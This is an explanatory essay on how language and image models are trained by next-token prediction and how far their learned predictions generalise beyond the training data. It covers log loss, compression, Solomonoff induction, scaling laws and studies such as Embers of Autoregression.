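# Next-token and next-pixel prediction, and how far learned predictions hold beyond the training data

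## How sequence models are trained to predict, and what it means to generalise

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each thing that might come next. Large language models, the systems behind present-day chatbots, begin their training on this task. Engineers feed the model an enormous body of text, and at every position an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of what actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is whatever comes next in the text. Images and video can also serve as training data once they are arranged as a sequence.

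Training a model to predict the next token or pixel is simple to describe, but people still disagree about what it produces. What a model learns by predicting its training text well may not hold for text, pictures or events unlike those in the training data, and these can differ from the training data in several ways.

### The objective

The unit of prediction is the token. In text a token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space; in an image it is a pixel value, or a code that stands for a small patch. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, give the formal version. A next-token model takes any prefix $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ and returns a probability distribution over the next token $x_t$. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence:

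$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots P(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

The chain rule of probability factors any distribution over sequences exactly into the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not in itself limit which distributions a model can represent, though this does not establish what a model will learn in practice.

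*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) applied the same product of conditional probabilities to images. Its network predicts pixels row by row from the top left, each from all the pixels before it. Within a pixel, it predicts the red value first, then green given red, then blue given both, choosing among 256 possible values each time. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole pixel as one token, but a small image of 128 by 128 pixels still takes 16,384 predictions in a row.

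Training also needs a score for each prediction. The standard one is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, averaged over all tokens in the data. Many papers call it cross-entropy. With the natural logarithm, a probability of 0.5 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605. Dividing these losses by 0.693 converts them to bits.

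Suppose a model reads the four-token sentence "The weather was nice" and gives the tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the prefix | Loss, natural log | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| weather | 1/64 | 4.159 | 6 |
| was | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| nice | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |

The product of the probabilities is 1/4096. The losses add up to 8.318, or 2.079 per token, and dividing by 0.693 converts this to 3 bits per token. The sentence's total surprisal is 12 bits, or 0.6 bits for each of its 20 characters. Researchers often prefer to compare models by bits per character or per byte, because different models cut the same text into different tokens. One bit is a factor of two in probability, so a model that gave "weather" 1/32 instead of 1/64 would lower the total by one bit.

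A model minimises its average log loss by giving the true probabilities. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, point out that "Yesterday, the weather was" could continue with "nice" or with "bad", and that the prefix doesn't determine which. Suppose "nice" follows in 70% of cases and "bad" in the other 30%. A model that gives "nice" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split and 1.10 bits for an overconfident model that gives "nice" 90%. Without more context, no model can average less than 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the continuation.

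Image results use the same scale. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a model that assigns equal probability to every possible value scores 8 bits per colour value. The best network that van den Oord and colleagues built scored 3.00. A compression program based on that network would need about 3 bits per colour value to store the images.

### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951, long before any machine could predict text well, Claude Shannon measured its predictability in bits. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes an experiment in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, using a 27-symbol alphabet of letters and the space, and learned the right character after each miss. In a typical run, the subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Most of the misses came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could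 continue in more ways.

In a second version of the experiment, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. These numbers, mostly ones, hold as much information as the passage, because someone who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the passage from them. Their entropy is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and Shannon also derived a lower bound from them. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at that context length to be between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with about 4.76 bits for 27 equally likely symbols.

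Shannon's estimate rested on thin evidence, since his wife was reportedly the only subject, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 683 people and 172,954 predictions, and estimated about 1.22 bits per character, which is close to Shannon's figure. They got this estimate by extending a fitted curve to unlimited context; the lowest upper bound they measured directly was about 1.41.

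A human guesser in this game only has to rank the letters, while a language model has to assign each one a probability. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) stresses this difference, which explains why Shannon could bound the entropy of English but not estimate it directly. With a language model, one can estimate it by adding up the log loss on real text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) does this with four fairly small models, and describes performance at the guessing game as essentially the training objective of such models. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss fell within Shannon's bounds. On general web text, it kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested. In a model whose training the researchers controlled, the loss at short context settled quickly and the gains at long context came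 much later. So the objective rewards using text from thousands of characters back, though only by a little per character, and the model learns to do this last.

### Teacher forcing and rollout

During training, the model predicts each token from the real text that precedes it. Even if it gave the second word a low probability, it receives the correct second word when it predicts the third. This is called teacher forcing. It is fast because the complete text is available from the start, so the model can score all positions at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position.

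To generate text, the model returns a distribution for the next token, and the program picks a token from it, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. This process is called a rollout. Unlike in training, the prefix includes the model's own output once the first token has been generated.

A model can do well under teacher forcing and badly in rollout, partly because errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and the model never recovers from a mistake, the chance of 100 correct steps is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, and it drops below one half at step 69. A mistake can also lead to a kind of prefix that never appeared in the training data. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. To address it, they randomly fed in either the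 true previous token or the model's own at each training step, using the true one less often as training went on. On image captions, this raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding in only the model's own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the problem in much larger models. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. To find out why, the researchers made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong, then scored only whether the model correctly added the next number to its previous total, whether or not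 that total was right. Accuracy fell somewhat by turn 100 even when all the earlier totals were correct, and it fell further when more of them were wrong. Larger models were no less affected by these errors.

That behaviour makes some sense as prediction, because another mistake is a likely continuation of a document full of arithmetic mistakes. "Thinking" models, which write out long working before they answer, were largely unaffected by errors in their history, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The weakness is therefore not inherent to models that produce one token at a time. Some critics make the stronger claim that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning certain tasks.

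Image models can also have low loss but produce poor rollouts. Van den Oord and colleagues compared two image models with similar log loss and found that one produced pictures with visibly better overall structure. Log loss averages over thousands of small local predictions, so it is a weak measure of whether the parts form a coherent scene.

### Base models and post-trained models

A model trained only by prediction is called a base model. It imitates the patterns of its training text, and nothing in its objective directly labels an answer as true or helpful. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Chatbots also go through post-training. Part of this continues next-token training on example conversations, often computing the loss only on the assistant's replies, as Sebastian Raschka notes. In another part, the model writes a whole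 answer, human preferences or an automatic check determine its score, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable. After that, the model's output probabilities are no longer estimates of what a human writer would put next. Thinking models are produced at this stage, so their successes cannot be attributed to prediction alone.

### What "generalise" can mean

In statistics, generalisation has a narrow meaning. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, say that a model generalises statistically when its performance on training data carries over to unseen data from the same distribution. For example, if a model learns addition from random sums of two numbers between 10 and 49, a held-out test would use sums from that range that happened not to appear in training, such as 23 + 41. Large language models comfortably pass this kind of test on text like their training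 data.

Other tests are out-of-distribution, and they differ in what changes. The sum 73 + 88 tests the adding model on values outside its training range, while a pair of ten-digit numbers tests it on a longer sequence than any it trained on. Success on longer sequences is called *length generalisation*, and it depends partly on what else is in the training data. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that a model trained on short examples of one task alongside long examples of a related task can also handle the first task at the longer lengths.

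Generalising to new combinations of known parts is another case. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a small example. A model learns to take the string APPL, replace each letter with the one thirteen places on in the alphabet, and then move the first letter to the end, which gives NCCY and then CCYN. PALP tests composition because it has the same letters in a new order. APPY contains Y, which was absent from training, so it can't be made by rearranging familiar letters.

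Generalising to later data is awkward because nobody chooses what changes. If a model is trained on news up to 2015 and tested on news from 2020, the names, events and wording all change at once. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to prepare models for later data by blending the weights of successive past versions, or by extending the trend in those weights. Across tasks ranging from news summaries to yearbook photographs, no method consistently beat using the latest model.

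These categories overlap, and researchers divide them differently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) identified six main types in the literature on language, including compositional, cross-lingual and cross-domain generalisation, and recorded the statistical kind of data shift on a separate axis. Performance on one kind of test partly predicts performance on the others. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) compared many model set-ups on finding time expressions in text. When one set-up did better than another on the ordinary test, it was very likely to do better on longer inputs, new combinations and deliberately tricky examples too. The ordinary test was a much less reliable guide to which set-up would do better when the subject domain changed strongly.

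### Inductive bias

Suppose the training data consist of the numbers 1, 2, 4. One rule doubles each number, and another adds 1, then 2, then 3. Both reproduce the data perfectly, so they have the same log loss on it, but the first continues with 8 and the second with 7. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one rule over the other. The bias may come from the design of the network, from the optimiser, or from a tendency to favour rules that are in some sense simpler.

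The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory generalise this point. Informally, averaged over every conceivable way the world could continue the data, all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, because for each world where the next number is 8 there is another where it is 7. A learner does better than others only if its bias suits the world it is in. The theorems do not rule out good generalisation, since the real world is nothing like a random draw from all conceivable ones, but they do imply that the training data alone cannot explain it.

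Reizinger and colleagues showed the same thing in a working language model. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on strings made of some number of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The researchers then gave the model prompts that break the second rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether it would still even up the counts (with *abaabb*, for example). Such prompts have probability zero in the training distribution, so how the model completes them doesn't affect the log loss. The model still matched the counts in 43.7% of cases, compared with zero for an untrained network. The researchers also used an extra training signal to push one model towards the first rule and another away from it. Both reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on the same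 prompts.

Hardly any prompt is strictly impossible in real text, but rarity has a similar effect. Reizinger and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of text, that two predictors can have arbitrarily close log losses even when only one of them can learn a task from examples in its prompt.

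## The view that good prediction requires understanding

One view is that a program cannot predict text really well without capturing whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a well-known version of this argument in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. His example is a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page the detective announces the culprit's name, and the model has to predict it. The model would have to follow the plot to do much better than guess among the suspects, because knowing only the author's vocabulary and style would help little.

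Sutskever claims that text is a "projection of the world", so a network that learns the correlations in text well enough comes to represent the process that produced them, including people, their motives and their situations. A model trained only on text can even learn visual facts, such as that red is closer to orange than to blue.

A model that considers six suspects equally likely incurs a log loss of 2.58 bits when the culprit is named, and a model that has solved the mystery avoids nearly all of that loss. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is less than 0.00003 bits per token. The training objective therefore favors solving the mystery only very slightly, and the argument depends on the same kind of understanding improving predictions in a great many other places.

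### What the lowest possible loss requires

Let $p$ be the distribution the text comes from and $q$ the model's distribution. Writing $q$ as $p$ times $q/p$ splits the expected log loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)]}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first part, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the data, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities are wrong. It is never negative. Since $\ln z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$, in natural logs $-D(p\,\|\,q)\le\sum p\,(q/p-1)=\sum q-\sum p\le 0$, where the sums run over every outcome that can occur. The divergence is zero only if $q=p$ for every outcome.

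In the earlier weather example, the entropy is 0.88 bits, so the overconfident model's loss of 1.10 bits includes a divergence of 0.22 bits, and the even split's loss of 1 bit includes a divergence of 0.12 bits.

For whole sequences, the divergence is a sum over positions:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The best predictor gives the true conditional distribution of the next token after every prefix that can occur in the data. If the next word depends on a story's plot or a law of physics, so do the correct probabilities.

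This result determines the model's outputs but not how it computes them. A giant table of correct probabilities would reach the same minimum. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible prefixes of just ten tokens, so a real model can't store such a table and has to find a shorter method. People who hold this view expect that method to resemble the process that produced the text, and researchers have found some representations of that kind inside trained networks. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) adds that the objective describes what shaped a model, not how the model works, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction.

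### Prediction as compression

A good predictor can also be used to compress data. Arithmetic coding, the standard method, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurred, then divides that part in the same way for the next symbol, repeating until the data ends. The compressed file is a binary fraction that identifies the final interval.

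Suppose the message is "aab" and the alphabet has only three letters. One predictor always gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a worse one always gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

| | Better predictor | Worse predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Interval after "a" | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/4 |
| Interval after "aa" | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/16 |
| Interval after "aab" | 1/8 to 3/16 | 1/64 to 1/32 |
| Final width | 1/16 | 1/64 |
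| Code | 0010 | 000001 |

The final width is the probability the predictor gave to the whole message, and the code is as long as the message's surprisal, 4 bits in one case and 6 in the other. To decompress the file, a program runs the same predictor and checks which symbol's interval contains the number. With less convenient probabilities, the code is less than two bits longer than the surprisal, however long the message is. Lowering the log loss and shrinking the file are therefore the same task.

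Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Language Modeling Is Compression* to test whether models trained mostly on text could compress other kinds of data. They cut greyscale photographs and recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes and kept the models' weights fixed, so a model could adapt only to the part of each piece it had already processed. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced the photographs to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, according to the results table; the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the photographs.

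These figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, and each test set was one gigabyte, so counting the model raises the compressed size to about 14,000% of the original. Chinchilla is therefore useless as a practical compressor for these test sets. Its size matters less to the question of whether training on text taught it to pick up new patterns, because its weights contained little or no image or audio data.

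The audio result has not held up widely. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) tested the same approach on music, birdsong and other recordings, and FLAC compressed the data better in nearly every case. On 8-bit bird recordings, FLAC shrank the data about sixfold and the language model about fourfold. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters helped little and often made compression worse. Text models can evidently pick up some regularities in unfamiliar data, but the LibriSpeech result was a favourable case.

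Sutskever hopes that compressing data really well means extracting all the "hidden secrets" in it. An early OpenAI network encouraged this idea because it was trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, yet one of its units came to track whether a review was positive. People disagree about whether the idea extends to scientific discovery, and Tom Zahavy has objected to treating discovery as compression.

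### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The strongest theoretical support for this view comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described a predictor that works for any computable source of data. It runs every possible prediction program $q$ and averages their probabilities, giving a program of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$:

$$S(x)=\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x)$$

Shorter programs count for more, which builds in a preference for simple explanations. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every program $q$

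$$-\log_2 S(x)\le -\log_2 q(x)+\ell(q)$$

If a 1,000-bit program gives the true probabilities, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 1,000 bits higher than that program's, no matter how many tokens are predicted.

The predictor's total error is therefore limited. Suppose the data are a fixed sequence of bits that a $k$-bit program can generate, and let $e_n$ be the probability the predictor gives to the wrong value of bit $n$. The total surprisal is at most about $k$ bits, or $k\ln 2$ nats. The surprisal of bit $n$ in nats, $-\ln(1-e_n)$, is at least $e_n$, so the errors add up to at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state the result in this form in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. For a 1,000-bit program, $k\ln 2$ is about 693. When the source is random, a similar bound applies to the squared difference between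 the predicted and true probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this as the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

The result assumes that the source is computable, and no computer can carry out the required sum over all programs. It also assumes that the predictor sees the true symbol after each guess, as in teacher forcing, so the bound does not cover a rollout. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur.

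The guarantee is weaker for real text, which mixes the predictable with the unpredictable. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, for example, every second bit repeats the one before, even if the other bits follow no pattern. Earlier work had shown that Solomonoff's predictor eventually gets such bits right, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that for some such patterns the sum of the errors grows without limit, although the sum of their squares stays finite.

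This ideal is relevant to trained networks because, when the training data come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest log loss is an average of those sources, reweighted at each step by how well each one fits the text so far. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use this to explain in-context learning, since such a predictor infers from the prompt which source produced it.

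### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor each product to predict what follows. With two-digit primes, being able to factor reduces the model's loss on the smaller prime from about 4 bits to almost zero. Nobody knows a practical way to factor products of very large primes, but the training objective would still reward a model that had one.

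Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. Researchers can write the results section of a scientific paper by running an experiment and reporting what they found, but predicting that section in advance could take more scientific insight than they had. A person may spend hours writing a passage that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. A good predictor must also anticipate the particular errors people make, which is different from being equally prone to them.

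Yudkowsky concludes from this that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several readers objected in the comments that being a human isn't a task with a fixed level of difficulty, and that almost any task, including chess, leaves room to do better than humans do. The narrower claim that log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability still holds. Whether a given network exceeds human ability depends on its design, its training and how often the relevant text appears. Lists of numbers with their prime factors are rare, for example, so learning to factor reduces the loss very little.

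### Scaling laws

If the divergence keeps falling, the view predicts that understanding should keep improving. Researchers can forecast the fall in loss quite precisely. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give the usual formula for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, each seen once:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

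The constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. $E$ estimates the entropy of the text, and the other terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. With $\beta=0.37$, taken from an earlier fit, doubling the data cuts the last term by about 23%, and halving that term takes about 6.5 times as much data. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N\times D$. As compute grows, the lowest loss comes from increasing $N$ and $D$ at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

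Researchers only partly understand why loss falls this way. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports an explanation from Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore. A network stores far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. Doubling the network's width roughly halves the interference. The exponent measured in real models was 0.91, compared with 1 in the theory. If this explanation is right, larger models improve partly because their concepts interfere less, which is not obviously the same as understanding the world better.

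The formula forecasts average loss, and Finzi and colleagues note that performance on most individual tasks improves as the loss falls. But the formula doesn't forecast which abilities will improve, or when. The day after GPT-4 came out, Sutskever told Huang that better next-word prediction was perhaps the most important difference between it and ChatGPT, but that GPT-4's reliability was a surprise.

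In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever was more doubtful and did not expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything. He said that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind, and that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever put part of the blame on reinforcement learning after the initial training, which was aimed too narrowly at the tests, so the interview doesn't settle how far prediction itself is at fault.

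### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could ever surpass humans. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person of exceptional insight would do. Even if no such person existed, he said, the model might extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can surpass the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in written records of online chess games. The models never saw a board or received the rules. The researchers trained each model only on games by players rated below a certain level, then rated it from its results in 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

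| Highest rating in training data | Model's approximate rating at low temperature | Better than its teachers? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | No significant gain over 1500 | No |

Temperature controls how a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a move. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. The models surpassed their teachers only at low temperature.

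Suppose, for example, that in some position players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose among six bad moves, each 10% of the time. At temperature 1, a perfect predictor also plays the best move 40% of the time. Near temperature zero, it plays the best move every time, because it picks the most common move and the players' mistakes are split among six moves. If 60% of players instead made the same mistake, the predictor would make that mistake every time.

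Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting in which every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, that a perfect predictor at temperature 1 can never beat the best player in its data, because its average result equals the average of theirs. In the model trained on players rated below 1000, they found that lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. They suggest the 1500 model failed because stronger players' choices vary less, so a vote among them has less to correct.

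So a predictor can exceed its sources, contrary to a common argument. But the voting mechanism only removes errors, and the researchers say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Voting can only select moves that many players already make, so the experiment doesn't test Sutskever's idea of extrapolating to a person who never existed.

### Where the theorems stop

The divergence formula averages over prefixes drawn from the training distribution, so it puts no limit on predictions after a prefix that never occurs there, as with the strings of *a*s and *b*s.

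Two predictors of calendar text are trained on correct statements about every date from 1901 to 2026. One has learned that every fourth year is a leap year. The other has also learned that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The year 2000 is a leap year under both rules, so the predictors assign the same probabilities to all the training text and therefore have the same loss. Given the prefix "The day after 28 February 2100 is", the first continues with "29 February" and the second, correctly, with "1 March".

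Defenders of the view reply that learners prefer simple rules, and that simple rules tend to be right. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this preference as common sense, and as necessary for coping with countless possible explanations. In the calendar example, though, the simpler rule is wrong. If the century exception takes 20 extra bits to write down, Solomonoff's predictor initially gives the simpler rule about a million times as much weight. It will get 2100 wrong and then correct itself. This is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, which limits the total error but doesn't guarantee a correct answer the first time an exception comes up.

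I think most defenders would say the better reply is that training data is diverse. One correct statement that 1900 was not a leap year is enough to separate the two rules, and real training text has many such statements, as well as explanations of the correct rule. With enough varied text, few rules can fit all of it and still be badly wrong, and experiments find that diversity often helps.

Rare text has only a weak influence on training, however. Suppose each predictor gives 99% to the answer its rule implies, and one line in a million concerns February 1900. The wrong rule then adds 6.6 bits to the loss on that line, but less than 0.00001 bits per line on average. Li and Teng proved a theorem about this problem. Suppose a near-perfect predictor of bits is changed so that, after a prefix with a probability of about one in a million, its next 1,000 predictions are coin flips. Its expected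 loss over a whole sequence rises by less than 0.001 bits. But for a source that always begins with that prefix, all 1,000 of those predictions are no better than chance.

They proved that a small excess loss guarantees a small average excess error when each source is as common in the test as it was in training. If the mixture changes but no source is more than $C$ times as common in the test as in training, the average excess error is still at most of the order of $\log C+C\eta$, where $\eta$ is the excess loss. If the test includes a source that was absent from training, no finite $C$ exists and the guarantee no longer applies. Adding training examples of a rare but important kind of text lowers $C$, which is a mathematical reason to add them.

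### What generalisation bounds prove

Low loss on the training text does not guarantee low loss on new text, even from the same distribution, because the model may have memorised the training text. Generalisation bounds give an upper limit on the difference between the two losses.

Finzi and colleagues produced a bound on expected loss that gives meaningful numbers for models with billions of parameters. The idea is that a model that compresses into few bits, relative to the amount of training data, can memorise little of that data. In a typical example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the bound guarantees an expected loss of at most about 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 is like choosing among 45. The guarantee is loose, but it is far better than uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens, which would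 give a loss of about 11 nats. In tests on the Pythia family of models, the bound became tighter as the models grew.

The bound covers only how well the model would predict the next token in each training context if that token were drawn afresh. It applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the model, and it doesn't cover the quality of the text the model generates. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from single tokens to whole sequences still needs explaining.

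Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, derive a generalization bound for transformers that depends on the number of training sequences, their maximum length and the number of parameters. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, assume that each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and that the training and test sequences come from the same process. Their bound on the gap between training and test performance is larger when the model retains more information about its particular training set, and when the influence of earlier tokens fades more slowly. If both stay the same, quadrupling the training data halves the bound.

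Kavian and colleagues also trained models with different context lengths on short children's stories and on a series of real-world measurements. Longer contexts often lowered the loss on both training and test data, but they typically lowered the training loss more, so the gap between the two widened even as the models predicted new sequences better. For the measurements, contexts longer than about 24 hours brought no statistically supported improvement.

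## The view that predictors reproduce the statistics of their data

Guarantees of this kind cover new text from the same source as the training data. Some researchers think predictors are competent on little beyond such text. On their view, a language model learns the statistics of its training text, and whether it answers a question correctly depends on how common that kind of question and that kind of answer were in the text. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, described language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison collected.

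The strong form of this view is that models have no general rules, only stored patterns and interpolation between them. A weaker form is that models do have rules but apply them less reliably to uncommon material. Under either form, models should make more errors on rare cases, so ordinary test scores can't distinguish between them.

### Keeping the rule and changing how common it is

"Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that to understand a language model, we should ask what problem shaped it, as biologists do with animals. Clark's nutcracker, for example, lives on seeds it buried months earlier, and it has a better spatial memory than related jays that depend less on stored food. Language models were shaped by the problem of predicting internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected probability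 to affect their answers even in tasks where it should be irrelevant.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding works the same way for every shift, but some shifts are much more common than others. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, appears in web text about 60 times as often as rot-2. The researchers told GPT-4 which shift was in use, showed it an example, and had it decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift from 1 to 25.

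GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at rot-1, 76% at rot-3 and about half at rot-13, the three most common shifts. At every other shift it got less than 3% right, including 2% at rot-2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 by counting along the alphabet would not fail at 2. The wrong answers were often fluent. For example, at rot-12, a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

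The match with frequency is not perfect, since rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample and GPT-4 did better on the other two. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents. Other tasks showed the same pattern, though:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rarer version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
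| Arithmetic | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Pig Latin | Usual ending, "-ay" | 39% | Invented ending, "-uv" | 13% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

To test whether sorting backwards is simply harder, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. It scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

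They then kept the task the same and varied the sentences, taking some from news articles and making others improbable by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order. When GPT-4 decoded rot-13, its accuracy was 51% if the correct answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable one. When it reversed a list of words, accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded text into rot-13, accuracy was 21% for probable inputs and 11% for improbable ones.

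Each coded sentence has only one correct answer, so it may seem odd that the answer's probability matters. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong candidate, and the second could not change the result. If its decoding is slightly imprecise, the first factor might be 0.9 for the right answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. The right answer is then favored by 90 to 1 if both are equally common, but the wrong answer is favored by about 11 to 1 if it is 1,000 times as common.

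When a predictor's decoding is uncertain, favouring common phrases is the correct policy because it lowers the average log loss on training text, so the defect is in the decoding, not in this policy.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. They used plain prompts with no step-by-step working, so these scores are not the best GPT-4 could do.

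### What changed with reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early thinking model (many papers call these reasoning models). McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, and most of the difference in scores between common and rare versions of the tasks disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

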